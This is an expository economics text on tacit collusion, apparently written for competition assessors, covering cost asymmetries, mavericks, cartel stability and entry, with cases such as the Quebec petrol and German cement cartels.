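Firms with the same capacity can still have different unit costs. Suppose two firms set prices in the earlier market, where the price is 20 minus total output, and one has no costs while the other has a cost of 4 per unit. The firm with higher costs prefers a higher price because it saves more on each sale it gives up. If one firm could set the price for both, the low-cost firm would choose 10 and its rival would choose 12.

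That disagreement is small here. If the firms split sales equally, the low-cost firm earns 50 at its own preferred price and 48 at its rival's, while the high-cost firm earns 30 at the low-cost firm's preferred price and 32 at its own. The low-cost firm's profit without an agreement is a bigger obstacle. In a price war, it can charge just under 4, a price its rival cannot match without losing money. It would then sell 16 units for a profit of 64, so it would refuse an equal split at any price.

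According to Ivaldi and colleagues, when costs differ, firms have no obvious price to agree on, and a low-cost firm is hard to discipline because its rivals can do it little harm.

### Dividing sales between a low-cost and a high-cost firm

Ivaldi and colleagues isolate the problem of discipline with a model in which every buyer will pay up to the same maximum, so both firms want the same price. Let that maximum be 1, the two firms' costs be 0 and c, and the low-cost firm's share of sales under the agreement be s. Profits per buyer are then as follows.

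| Firm | Colluding (C) | Cheating (D) | Punishment (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | s | 1 | c |
| High-cost | (1 − s)(1 − c) | 1 − c | 0 |

During punishment, the low-cost firm charges just under c and serves the whole market. The usual formula, (D − C) / (D − P), gives a threshold of (1 − s) / (1 − c) for the low-cost firm and s for the high-cost firm.

With an equal split of sales, the low-cost firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 / (1 − c), while its rival needs only 0.5. Giving the low-cost firm a larger share lowers its threshold and raises its rival's. The agreement is easiest to sustain when the low-cost firm's share is 1 / (2 − c), which makes both firms' thresholds equal to 1 / (2 − c).

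| Cost gap (c) | δ*, equal split | Low-cost firm's share in the easiest split | δ*, easiest split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 56% | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 63% | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | none | 71% | 0.71 |

Much of the difficulty that unequal costs create for collusion comes from the sharing rule. At a cost gap of 0.4, the firms could sustain an equal split only at interest rates up to 20% per period, but the split that is easiest to sustain would hold at rates up to 60%. In general, for a cost gap of c, the limit is 1 − 2c for an equal split and 1 − c for the easiest one, so an equal split doubles the effect of the cost gap.

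An assessor who finds a cost gap should next ask how the firms could divide their sales. Firms that cannot talk may well settle on equal shares because an equal split is obvious. The split that makes collusion easiest to sustain depends on the firms' costs, and a firm may know its rival's costs only roughly.

A firm with low costs and a small share of sales has the strongest reason to break the agreement. If c is 0.2 and the low-cost firm has 30% of sales, its threshold discount factor is 0.88. With 20% of sales, it earns as much from competing as from colluding, so it won't stay in the agreement however patient it is.

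A better product has the same effect as a lower cost. Suppose neither firm has any costs, and buyers will pay 1 for one firm's product and 1.25 for the other's. In a price war, the firm with the better product can charge just under 0.25 and still sell to everyone. The thresholds are the same as for a cost gap of 0.2, which are 0.63 with an equal split and 0.56 with the split that is easiest to sustain. The firms must also agree on two prices exactly 0.25 apart, since with any other gap all the buyers would choose the same firm.

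Products may also differ without one being better, as when some buyers prefer one brand and some another. Ivaldi and colleagues find that this has an ambiguous effect on collusion. A price cut wins fewer of a rival's customers, so a firm gains less by cheating, but its rivals can also punish it less severely. Firms may also find it harder to work out from their own sales what a rival has done.

The laboratory evidence on unequal costs and products is limited but agrees with the theory. Ivaldi and colleagues cite experiments by Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992) in which pairs of players were more likely to cooperate when their costs were equal. In Horstmann's price-setting markets, collusion scores were a little over half as high when one firm had a better product as when the firms were equal. The markets with equal and unequal firms came from separate experiments, so other differences in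 design may explain part of the gap.

### Who cheats and who stops punishing

The low-cost firm is usually the larger one, so the example suggests watching the large firm for cheating. Some other models suggest watching the small firm instead.

Vasconcelos (2005), in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, studied firms that choose quantities and own unequal shares of an asset that lowers their costs. Summarising this and related work in *Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy*, Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2007) write that a small, inefficient firm gains least from the agreement compared with what it could earn by cheating, because it has the most business to take from others. A large firm loses proportionally more during the punishment, so it has more reason to abandon the punishment.

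The two accounts differ mainly because they assume different punishments. In the worked example, the firms punish by returning to ordinary competition, which suits a low-cost firm. Vasconcelos assumes a "carrot and stick" punishment, in which a firm with a large share of sales bears most of the cost of the initial overproduction. He concludes that a merger hinders collusion if it makes holdings of the asset more unequal.

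In *The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets*, Kühn (2004) found the same pattern among firms with equal costs but different numbers of products. To see why, suppose one firm owns eight of ten equally popular brands and its only rival owns two. Production costs nothing. Each brand's unit sales equal 10 minus its price, minus twice the amount by which its price exceeds the average price of all ten brands.

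The most profitable common price is 5, at which each brand earns 25. The small firm can raise its profit to 31 per brand by cutting its prices to about 3.5. The large firm can reach only 25.7, because it has just two rival brands to take sales from.

During a punishment, the large firm instead has more to gain from deviating. If both firms are supposed to charge 1, each brand earns 9. The small firm could earn 12.9 per brand by raising its prices, but the large firm could earn 19.3 because its customers would have few cheaper brands to turn to.

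In Kühn's model, the highest price the firms can sustain depends on the smallest firm's temptation to undercut and the largest firm's temptation to stop punishing. Moving a brand to the smallest firm raises that price, while moving one to the largest firm lowers it if the smallest firm stays the same size. A firm that is large enough relative to the rest of the market cannot take part in collusion, because nobody would believe its threat to cut prices.

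These results assume that all firms charge the same price at every stage, including during punishments. Kühn also calculated what two firms could achieve with the best punishments available, allowing their prices to differ. As fairly similar firms became less alike, the one that gained brands raised its prices and the other lowered its own, but their profits still fell. When the firms were already very unequal, further inequality raised profits, because they were setting prices much as they would without an agreement.

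An assessor should therefore ask what the smallest firm would gain by undercutting the others, and whether the largest would go through with a price war that would cost it more than any other firm.

### Harsher punishments and side payments

A low-cost firm can be hard to discipline because it does well under competition, so its rivals need a punishment that leaves it worse off than competition would. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, showed that such a punishment exists. After the low-cost firm cheats, a rival offers to sell at the low-cost firm's unit cost. The low-cost firm has to match that price and makes no profit. The rival is pricing below its own cost, but it loses nothing as long as every buyer goes to the low-cost firm.

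In the worked example, this reduces P to zero for both firms and brings the threshold for an equal split back to 0.50, whatever the cost gap.

This punishment requires the rival to take a risk for no immediate reward, since it would lose money on any buyer who did turn up, and economists commonly dismiss such pricing as implausible. Miklós-Thal replies that three or more firms could take turns at it, and that two firms could confine it to a short first stage before they go back to colluding. The punishment also doesn't resolve the firms' disagreement over price. When they prefer different prices and cannot pay each other, an agreement that is best for them jointly sets a price above the one the low-cost firm would choose. That firm then gains from cheating both by winning extra customers and by moving the price to the level it prefers. Such agreements need a discount factor above 0.50 even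 with the harshest punishments.

Side payments can do more, because the low-cost firm can make everything and pay its rival to stay idle, which saves the firms c on every unit the rival would have made. If c is 0.4 and the payment is 0.3 per buyer, the low-cost firm keeps 0.7. If it refused to pay, it would earn 1 once and then 0.4 in each period of ordinary competition, so its threshold is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.50. The rival receives 0.3 for producing nothing and could earn 0.6 once by undercutting, so its threshold is also 0.50.

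Miklós-Thal also finds, more surprisingly, that unequal costs make collusion easier when firms can use both side payments and the harsher punishment. The idle firm would gain less by cheating because it would have to produce at its own high cost. The table applies each arrangement to the worked example.

| Arrangement | δ*, c = 0 | δ*, c = 0.2 | δ*, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, ordinary punishment | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
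| Easiest split, ordinary punishment | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Equal split, harsher punishment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Side payments, ordinary punishment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Side payments, harsher punishment | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Direct payments between competitors are usually illegal, but Miklós-Thal lists cartels that made them. Dairies that rigged bids for school milk in Florida compensated cartel members who agreed not to bid. In the worldwide cartel for lysine, an animal-feed additive, firms that sold more than their allotment compensated the others by buying from them. An undercover detective who joined New York's rubbish-collection cartel paid more than $790,000 in "dues" and compensation to other firms.

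Ivaldi and colleagues think such schemes are implausible without an explicit agreement, so the last two rows of the table are most relevant to firms that communicate explicitly. A cost gap remains a serious obstacle for firms that only observe one another's behavior.

When firms meet in several markets, one firm's advantage in one market may also offset its rival's in another, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out. Suppose the two firms in the example compete in two markets of equal size, and each is the low-cost firm in one of them. If each serves only the market where its costs are lower, the threshold is 0.50 for any cost gap, and neither has to pay the other. An assessor who looked at either market alone would overestimate how hard it is to collude.

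### Waiting as a form of payment

Petrol stations can't easily use quotas, because drivers choose where to fill up. *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers* (Clark and Houde, 2013) describes how colluding stations in four Quebec cities still shifted sales towards the members with the most reason to cheat. It covers 128 stations and relies mainly on extracts and summaries of phone calls that Canada's Competition Bureau recorded in 2005 and 2006.

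The firms' costs differed a good deal. Ultramar, the largest chain, belonged to a company with its own refinery. Canadian Tire, a hardware chain, and Maxi, a supermarket chain, sold cheap petrol to draw shoppers into their stores. These two had low costs and very few stations, so they had the most to gain by undercutting. The organisers ran large networks with higher costs and benefited most from a high price.

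To raise the price, the organisers settled the new level and a starting time with the other members, then agreed a later time with Ultramar and the two store chains. In Victoriaville, one of the four cities, an increase took 65 calls on average. The low-cost chains raised their prices about two and a half hours after the organisers in Victoriaville and just over an hour after them in Thetford Mines, and during the delay they had the lowest prices in town. A manager in Sherbrooke who was waiting for Ultramar to raise its price complained, "There are people lined up into the streets, the lot is full." Ultramar was also allowed to cut prices first when costs fell, and it started nine of the ten recorded price cuts in Victoriaville.

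Delays were shorter when the planned increase was larger, since each hour then cost the early movers more, and longer when more time had passed since the last increase. The members also argued about how long the delays should be. In Magog, Ultramar stretched its delay from early morning until late afternoon. When the others could not persuade it to move sooner, they began raising their prices at closing time, so that Ultramar could check them and follow the next morning.

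Clark and Houde estimate that these delays increased the low-cost chains' sales by about 4% in Victoriaville and 6% in the other markets. The figures depend on strong assumptions. Prices rose in only about one week in six in Victoriaville, so a 4% gain requires very large numbers of drivers to have switched during each delay. Clark and Houde also assume that drivers would hurry to fill up before the increase, so that each delay captured a full day's demand although it lasted about half a day. In their simulations, the transfers allowed the cartel to deter all cheating with price wars up to 27 weeks shorter than it would have needed without them.

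The Bureau had not yet proved its allegations in court when Clark and Houde wrote, but seven companies and 27 individuals had pleaded guilty by September 2012. The last trial took place in autumn 2019, according to *The Retail Gasoline Price-Fixing Cartel in Québec*.

Price differences can look like competition even when firms are colluding. In this case, Ultramar undercut the whole town for an afternoon, but the recorded calls show that the other stations expected the delay and had planned around it.

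### When one firm has to pay for the organising

Running a cartel costs money, and the members may not be able to share the cost. One firm may have to raise its price first, monitor the others or buy out a troublesome rival. Ganslandt and colleagues assume that the most efficient firm pays the whole cost, and find that moderate inequality can then help collusion.

Suppose organising collusion costs 10 per period. If colluding would bring two equal firms an extra 8 each, neither will pay to organise it. If the larger firm instead gains 12 and the smaller 4, the larger firm has a reason to pay. With still greater inequality, the smaller firm gains so little from the agreement that it prefers to cheat.

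This result requires a sharing rule under which the large firm's gain grows with inequality. In the model, this happens if the firms maximise joint profit or each raises its price by the same amount. If they keep the market shares they had under competition, the large firm's gain shrinks as inequality grows, and the cost of organising makes unequal firms even less likely to collude.

Ganslandt and colleagues point to the European cartel in insulated heating pipes, in which the engineering group ABB bore most of the costs. When an outsider, Powerpipe, tried to expand, ABB hired away Powerpipe's managing director and other key employees on terms the European Commission called apparently exceptional. A later version of the argument, *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* (Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, 2012), warns that blocking a merger because it would leave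 two equal rivals may lead to a different merger that leaves two moderately unequal ones, which are more likely to collude.

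## How to find firms that stay outside or break ranks

Firms with similar capacities and costs may still fail to sustain an agreement because some rivals never joined or because one member wants more than the agreement allows. The outsiders, which economists call a competitive fringe, sell at the higher price without restricting their own output, and the more they expand, the less the members gain. A maverick is a firm, inside or outside the agreement, that has unusually strong reasons to compete and whose conduct limits what the others can sustain.

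An assessor mainly needs to know how much a fringe can expand, but assessing a suspected maverick means finding out what the firm wants and whether the other firms could collude without it.

### Whether anyone would gain by leaving or joining

Stigler remarked in 1950 that firms would give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation", because the outsider gets the same price and sells more. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues asked whether this advantage makes every cartel unstable. They call a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining.

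Let M(k) be each member's profit when k firms belong to the cartel, and O(k) each outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, so M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining, so O(k) ≥ M(k + 1). A firm that leaves earns O(k − 1) rather than the O(k) that outsiders earned before it left, because its departure lowers the price.

In their model, the firms are identical and each extra unit costs more to make than the last. The cartel sets the price, and each outsider sells until one more unit would cost more than that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, but a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. You can find one by starting with a single member and adding firms as long as an outsider would gain by joining. When no outsider would, the cartel is externally stable. It is also internally stable, because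 the last firm to join gained by doing so and the members are identical, so none would gain by leaving.

In their example, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the market has four firms or four hundred. The table shows profits in a market of ten firms, with profit under competition set at 100.

| Members of the cartel | Member's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
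| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

A member of the three-firm cartel earns 102.3 and would earn 102.0 if it left. An outsider earns 104.7 and would earn 104.2 if it joined. The cartel is therefore stable, but it raises the price by only 2.3%. A cartel of all ten firms would raise it by 33%, though any member would gain by leaving.

### Four firms out of five

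In that example, rising costs limit how much the outsiders expand. If outsiders can expand cheaply, the members may gain nothing. *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986) gives formulas for a Cournot market in which the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. This is the earlier Cournot example, rescaled so that profits are divided by 400.

When five firms compete, each sells 1/6 at a price of 1/6 and earns 1/36. Now suppose four of them choose their output as if they were one firm. The market then has in effect two sellers, each selling 1/3 at a price of 1/3. The four members share a profit of 1/9, so each earns 1/36, the same as before. The outsider's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/9. The members cut their combined output by 1/3, and the outsider offset half of that cut by producing more.

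In general, when m of n firms restrict output together, they gain only if m(n − m + 2)² is less than (n + 1)².

| Number of firms | Fewest that gain by restricting output together |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 (4 break even) |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 |

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that a merger can reduce the joint profits of the firms that merge, and the same arithmetic applies to a cartel. Ziss (2004), in *Horizontal mergers and successive oligopoly*, summarises their result for linear demand as saying that firms need at least 80% of the market to gain from merging.

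The 80% figure depends on how strongly outsiders respond. Ziss notes that mergers are more likely to be profitable if costs rise with output, if products differ, or if the merged firm can commit to its output first. Selten's cartel could commit first, which is why four of his five firms could gain without the fifth.

Like Selten's model, these calculations assume that the other firms keep colluding when one stays out. A firm that leaves a cartel of all five gains only if the other four do so. In a discussion printed with the paper by d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, the economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that members could threaten to stop colluding if a firm left. That threat is easy to believe in this example, because the remaining four earn 1/36 each whether or not they collude.

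### Why small firms stay out

When firms are identical, theory cannot predict which of them will join a cartel. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) studies price-setting firms with equal costs but different capacities. Cartel members divide their sales in proportion to capacity. Outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything they can make, leaving the remaining buyers to the members.

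One of their examples has eight firms, with capacities of 40, 40, 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10. Production costs nothing, and the number of units buyers want is 100 minus the price. If the two largest firms collude, the outsiders sell all 90 of their units, and the pair does best by selling a total of 5 units at a price of 5. Each of the two earns 12.5, while an outsider with only 10 units earns 50. Neither large firm will leave the cartel, though, because the other could not keep the price above zero alone. The collusion holds only if the firms are patient, with a discount factor of about 0.94 or more.

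The next table shows what an outsider would get by joining this pair.

| Outsider's capacity | Profit outside | Price if it joins | Its sales if it joins | Profit inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 20 | 100 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 40 | 200 | 25 | 8.3 | 208 |

A larger firm raises the price more by joining the cartel and keeps a larger fraction of its sales. No outsider has the 40 units it would need to gain from joining, but two of those with 20 units could merge. The merged firm would join, and the price would rise from 5 to 25, although neither original firm had belonged to the cartel. In simulations with six to ten firms, Bos and Harrington found that the mergers with the largest effect on price combined a medium-sized firm with another medium-sized or small one.

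An assessor has to check only two firms to test whether a cartel in this model is stable. If the smallest member prefers to stay, so do the larger members, and if the largest outsider prefers to stay out, so do the smaller outsiders.

The result depends partly on the sharing rule, since a cartel could offer a small firm more than its proportional share. After the merger in the example, a firm with 20 units would join for 41% of the cartel's sales, and the existing members would still gain. But each of them has twice the newcomer's capacity and would get less than half its sales, which Bos and Harrington think is unrealistic. They add that existing small members might demand better terms too, and cite a sample of international cartels in which almost half collapsed over how to divide the profits.

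Many real cartels have left some firms out. Bos and Harrington cite a study of American cases from 1963 to 1972 in which about two-thirds of the cartels with known market shares were incomplete, and another in which 53 of 54 international cartels were incomplete. The citric acid cartel of the 1990s had 60% of world production and did not include the Chinese suppliers. That is well below 80%, so the outsiders presumably could not expand quickly. Outsiders may still expand over time. The vitamin B1 cartel's share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% in three years as Chinese supply grew.

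### What makes a firm a maverick

A small outsider that sells all it can at just under the cartel's price is a nuisance the members can allow for, but a maverick has more influence. In *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, Baker (2002) proposed that courts build their analysis of collusion around the maverick, the firm that "constrains prices when industry coordination is incomplete". Coordination is incomplete when firms keep the price above the competitive level but below the one that would maximise their joint profit.

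Suppose five firms need one another's cooperation, and the highest prices they are willing to charge are 9, 11, 11, 12 and 12. The group cannot charge more than 9. If the first firm's costs rose and it became willing to charge 10, every firm's price would rise to 10. If one of the firms at 12 became willing to charge 15, the price would stay at 9. The first firm is the maverick because its incentives determine the market price.

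Baker suggests three kinds of evidence for identifying such a firm:

- Its conduct, such as a record of refusing to follow price increases that its rivals then had to abandon.
- Natural experiments, meaning events that changed one firm's incentives and left the others' alone. If a new owner takes over the suspected maverick and prices rise across the whole market, the suspicion was probably right.
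- Features that give a firm reason to compete, such as low costs or spare capacity.

If the evidence does not settle the matter, Baker would fall back on the older presumption that a merger is harmful when it makes a concentrated market much more concentrated.

*A Method to Identify Maverick Firms* proposes a test based on prices. Firms that collude fully charge the monopoly price however many of them there are. If a maverick prevents this, the price should be close to the Cournot level and fall as the number of firms rises. The paper applies the test to US airline tickets from 2000 to 2004, with Southwest Airlines as the suspected maverick.

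Different tests can point to different firms. Bromfield (2017) used several statistical methods to look for the maverick among British banks and building societies offering deposit accounts between 2000 and 2009, and got contrasting results. He also found that the European Commission had used the term "maverick" inconsistently, often in cases unrelated to tacit collusion.

### Whether the label explains anything

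*Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020), a post on the competition law blog Truth on the Market, argues that the concept of a maverick firm is empty. If firms face the same costs and demand, each gains by undercutting the rest, so either all are mavericks or none is. If one firm differs from the others or likes to compete, the modeler has assumed the conclusion.

According to Bromfield and Olczak, the economist John Kwoka wrote the first theoretical paper on mavericks and modelled them as firms that compete especially hard. Such a model can show what follows if a market has a maverick, including why a rival might want to buy it, but it doesn't help anyone find one.

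The objection is weaker when an assessor can measure the difference between firms in advance. In the earlier example of three firms with equal sales, capacities alone identified the firm most tempted to cheat before it had cut its prices. *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* takes a similar approach. It defines a maverick precisely and measures the risk of coordination by identifying the subsets of firms in which each member would find it worthwhile to take part in dividing up a market. The result depends on factors such as outside competition, buyer power and how alike the firms are.

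Critics rightly object when assessors infer a firm's incentives from its price cuts and then use those incentives to explain the same cuts. An assessor can avoid this by writing down, before looking at the firm's pricing, what the firm would gain by breaking ranks.

### The German cement cartel

Large firms may be the most likely to join a cartel, but they don't always stay content with it. Readymix, for example, wanted to outgrow its share of the German cement cartel. Harrington and colleagues reconstructed what happened from court documents and the invoices of 36 customers.

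The German cement cartel existed from at least 1991 and consisted of the country's six largest cement makers, which had 86% of national capacity in 2005. They ran separate agreements for the north, south, east and west, with sales quotas based largely on history. In the south, for example, quotas followed average market shares from 1979 to 1989. In the east, where the firms had bought state-owned plants after reunification, quotas followed the plants' capacities under the East German government. Members reported their production to the trade association so each could check on the others.

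Readymix belonged to the eastern and western cartels. Expecting a building boom, it spent heavily on a plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin, and by 1999 the plant made up 40% of its German capacity. A quota based on the past left much of this idle, so Readymix cheated. Between 1993 and 1997, by a rival's calculation, it hid about 4 million of the 10.4 million tonnes it produced there. (Readymix admitted to 2.9 million.)

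The other members found out, but the cartel survived. Readymix cut its output back to the agreed level and compensated two of them, in one case by giving up 70,500 tonnes of quota a year from 1999 to 2001. According to the court, it "choked back its anger" because it wanted to avoid open competition.

Demand then collapsed as the number of new buildings in eastern Germany fell from about 65,000 in 1997 to 34,000 in 2002. Readymix's quota was worth less just when it needed more orders to keep its new plant busy. In November 2001, Readymix announced that it would start supplying its own concrete subsidiaries in southern Germany, which had been buying cement from members of the southern cartel, and it began doing so in February 2002.

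Readymix's rivals did not retaliate at once, and might have settled for compensation again. But Readymix had already cut its list prices by about €32 a tonne in the quarter after the announcement. Its list price for a common grade of cement was now about €60, below the roughly €66 that customers had been paying after discounts. Secret discounts would have been harder for rivals to detect, but would have reached only the buyers Readymix negotiated with. Harrington and colleagues infer that Readymix expected the cartel to end and wanted as many new customers as it could get.

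The other five mostly kept their list prices and gave larger discounts. The table shows how far prices after discounts had fallen from their level under the cartel, in euros per tonne.

| Year | Readymix | The other five |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 19.5 | 8.7 |
| 2003 | 9.1 | 28.7 |
| 2004 | 16.1 | 21.3 |
| 2005 | 19.0 | 21.7 |

By 2005 the difference between them could have been due to chance. One member had meanwhile sought amnesty from the competition authority. In 2003 HeidelbergCement tried to buy Readymix, which would have removed the firm that broke the cartel, but the authority blocked the purchase.

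The invoices cover only about 4% of German cement sales, so they cannot show whether Readymix gained market share. The account of its motives is more convincing because other cartels had similar trouble. In the lysine cartel, the Korean firm Sewon was building a plant and wanted to sell 50,000 tonnes in 1995, but the others were offering it only 39,000. Sewon eventually said it could cooperate on price but not on quantities. Chinook, a member of the choline chloride cartel, rejected its quota after opening a plant in Singapore and stopped attending meetings.

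Harrington and colleagues point out that existing theory does not explain why a member would cheat openly and risk destroying the cartel. In the standard model, firms that foresee such cheating never reach an agreement. The cement firms did not foresee it because nobody expected the slump.

### Signs to look for

When some firms stay outside the collusion, the assessor should compare the output that members would withhold with the output that outsiders could add, and estimate what adding it would cost them. Outsiders whose market share has grown since the restraint began are already weakening it. The assessor should consider separately whether new firms could enter.

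Several facts suggest that a member may break ranks:

- It has added capacity since the members fixed their shares, or is building more.
- Demand is falling where that capacity is.
- It buys from other members something that it could make itself, as Readymix's concrete business did.
- Its managers have promised growth in sales or market share, or earn bonuses for it.
- The others have caught it cheating before and settled the matter without changing its quota. Its idle plant is still there.

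The most common mistake is to take any aggressive firm for a maverick. Ultramar undercut the other petrol stations in Quebec for hours at a time, but with the cartel's consent. A small outsider may always charge the lowest price yet barely affect the market price, because it has nothing more to sell. A firm that cuts its prices sharply may be punishing another firm. In 2003, Readymix's prices had fallen by only a third as much as its rivals', so an assessor who looked at that year alone would have picked the wrong firm as the maverick.

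## How to judge whether new firms will enter

Earlier sections treated the number of firms as fixed, but collusion can change it. High profits attract new firms, and each one takes a share of the profit and raises δ*. A profitable agreement can therefore attract enough new firms to end the collusion.

### How many firms collusion can support

Suppose firms set prices and earn 100 per period in total by colluding. Each pays 15 per period for its plant, whether or not it sells anything. Six firms would earn 16.7 each, which covers the cost, but seven would earn only 14.3. If anyone can enter, collusion could attract up to six firms.

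Six firms need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.83 to collude. The cost of the plant doesn't change this threshold, because a firm pays it whether it colludes, cheats or competes. If δ is 0.85, all six can collude and each keeps 1.7 after paying for its plant. If δ is 0.80, at most five can collude. They earn 20 each, which might attract a sixth firm, but its entry would end the collusion and all six would lose 15 per period.

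At a δ of 0.80, whether the sixth firm enters therefore depends on how it expects the others to respond. If it expects them to make room for it, it enters and all six firms lose. If it expects a price war, it stays out and the five can go on colluding. High profits that attract no entrants are thus weak evidence that entry is difficult. An assessor should estimate what a newcomer would earn after entering, which may be far less than the incumbents earn now.

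The prospect of entry can weaken collusion before anyone enters. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two price-setting firms and a newcomer that might enter in any future period, sell at cost and then leave. A firm that cheats gains as much as before but has less to lose, because entry might have eliminated some of its future profit anyway. If the probability of entry is µ, the threshold is 1 / (2 − µ). A 20% chance of entry raises it from 0.50 to 0.56, and a 50% chance raises it to 0.67, as much as a permanent third member would.

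### Whether the incumbents make room

Economists have modelled several ways colluding firms might treat a newcomer. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) summarises a 1989 paper by Joseph Harrington in which the incumbents threaten punishments harsh enough to make entry unprofitable, and so keep the full monopoly profit.

Incumbents that compete on quantity need harsh punishments to deter entry. In the earlier Cournot example, a third firm would earn 25 per period even if its arrival ended the collusion, so it would enter if a plant cost 15. To keep it out, the two incumbents would have to threaten to overproduce for a while, as in the "carrot and stick" strategies described earlier. Price-setting firms with equal costs need only threaten ordinary competition, under which a newcomer would earn nothing.

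The difficulty is that once a newcomer has built its plant, everyone may do better by including it in the agreement. *Sustainable collusion in oligopoly with free entry* (Friedman and Thisse, 1994) therefore studies an agreement that admits newcomers gradually. An entrant at first earns only slightly more than it would under competition, and its output then rises until it is a full partner.

The price-setting example shows how a slow start can discourage entry. Suppose five firms are colluding and δ is 0.9. A sixth firm would enter if it got an equal share from the first period, because that share would be worth 167 and its plant would cost 150. If the incumbents instead allowed it no sales for the first two periods and an equal share after that, entry would be worth only 135, and it would stay out. A firm that entered anyway would still earn more by accepting the delay than by undercutting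 the others, which would earn it 100 once.

Vasconcelos gives two practical reasons to expect incumbents to accommodate entrants. Firms in growing markets typically do so, and an entrant that a cartel tries to force out has a strong incentive to report the cartel to the authorities. But accommodating one entrant may encourage others. In the example, entry stops at six firms because a seventh could not cover its costs, but more firms would enter if plants were cheaper.

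Incumbents could instead buy the newcomer, but this can also attract more entrants. If δ is 0.80, collusion among five firms is worth 500 in total, and their plants cost 375, which leaves 125. A new plant costs 75. If the five firms pay slightly more than that for each newcomer, anyone can profit by building a plant and selling it to them. The remaining 125 would cover one purchase but not two.

A price war may deter later entrants as well as the current one, but it also reduces the incumbents' own profits. They have more reason to fight if the newcomer might go bankrupt. Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* models firms that can fail during a price war and never return. If no new firms can enter, and under some other conditions, patient firms do not collude at all and fight until at most one is left. The possibility of entry can make collusion easier, presumably because the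 winner of a price war could not count on keeping its monopoly.

Incumbents may also try to keep newcomers out by controlling something the newcomers need, such as distributors. British cartels of the 1950s tried this with exclusive dealing and special discounts, but *Unprofitable Cartels* (Symeonidis, 2024) reports that these often failed to stop entry. The cartels usually preferred to admit a powerful outsider rather than compete with it. Governments can raise barriers more effectively. Tariffs and import controls protected many of the same cartels from foreign competition, and a mobile phone company cannot build a network without a licence to use radio frequencies.

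Entry doesn't always make a market more competitive. Turner (2024), in *Deteriorating Market Conditions and Cartel Formation under Manager Loss Aversion*, points out that cartels often form after business gets worse, including after a new competitor arrives. Standard models do not predict this. Turner argues that managers particularly dislike losses, so they have more reason to collude when profits fall.

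### Why expected entry can end collusion early

Growth makes collusion easier if it does not attract new firms. Vasconcelos studied the case where it does. In the model, two firms choose quantities in a market that grows at a steady rate, and a third can enter at any time by paying a one-off cost. The incumbents include the entrant in their collusive agreement as soon as it arrives.

The table shows each incumbent's profit per period, using the figures from the earlier Cournot example. It leaves out growth, which raises all the profits by the same proportion.

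| Situation | Profit |
|---|---|
| Two firms collude | 50 |
| One of the two cheats (cheater's profit) | 56.25 |
| Two firms compete | 44.4 |
| Three firms collude | 33.3 |
| Three firms compete | 25 |

Suppose the third firm will enter next period if the collusion continues. An incumbent that keeps to the agreement earns 50 now and 33.3 per period afterwards. If it cheats, it earns 56.25 now, and the two firms go back to competing. The third firm can then expect only 25 per period instead of 33.3, so by Vasconcelos's formulas it waits until the market is a third larger. Until then the cheater earns 44.4 per period, more than the 33.3 it would have earned by colluding with two partners.

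If the market grows by 10% per period, the delay is about three periods. The two incumbents can then sustain full collusion just before entry only if their discount factor, multiplied by 1.1 to allow for growth, is at least 0.86. The threshold is 0.57 for the three firms after entry and 0.53 for two firms with no prospect of entry.

Collusion can be impossible before entry even where three firms could collude perfectly afterwards. If the incumbents know that collusion will fail in the last period before entry, they have no reason to keep to it in earlier periods either. They can collude throughout if the discount factor is high enough or growth is fast enough. An assessor of a growing market should ask whether the incumbents expect entry and how soon.

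### A fourth mobile operator in France

Until 2012 France had three mobile network operators: Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom. In 2010 the regulator granted a licence to a fourth, Free Mobile, which launched in January 2012. In the months before the launch, each incumbent introduced a low-cost brand. From late 2011 to the end of 2014, Free charged about €12 a month on average, the low-cost brands about €16, and the incumbents' main brands between €26 and €32. By the end of 2014, Free had about 20% of the market and the low-cost brands 14%.

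In *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion*, Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021) asked why the incumbents had not launched low-cost brands earlier. A cheap brand takes customers from rivals, but also from the same company's more expensive plans. To measure both effects, they estimated how customers chose among plans and calculated what each company would have earned with and without its new brand.

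The timing is hard to explain if each company was acting alone. Not counting the cost of running the brand, Orange would have gained €429 million over three years by launching its low-cost brand while its rivals did not and Free stayed out. Once Free and the other low-cost brands were in the market, Orange would have lost €354 million by not having one. So if the brand was worth its running cost in 2012, it would have been worth it earlier too. The same was true of SFR and Bouygues.

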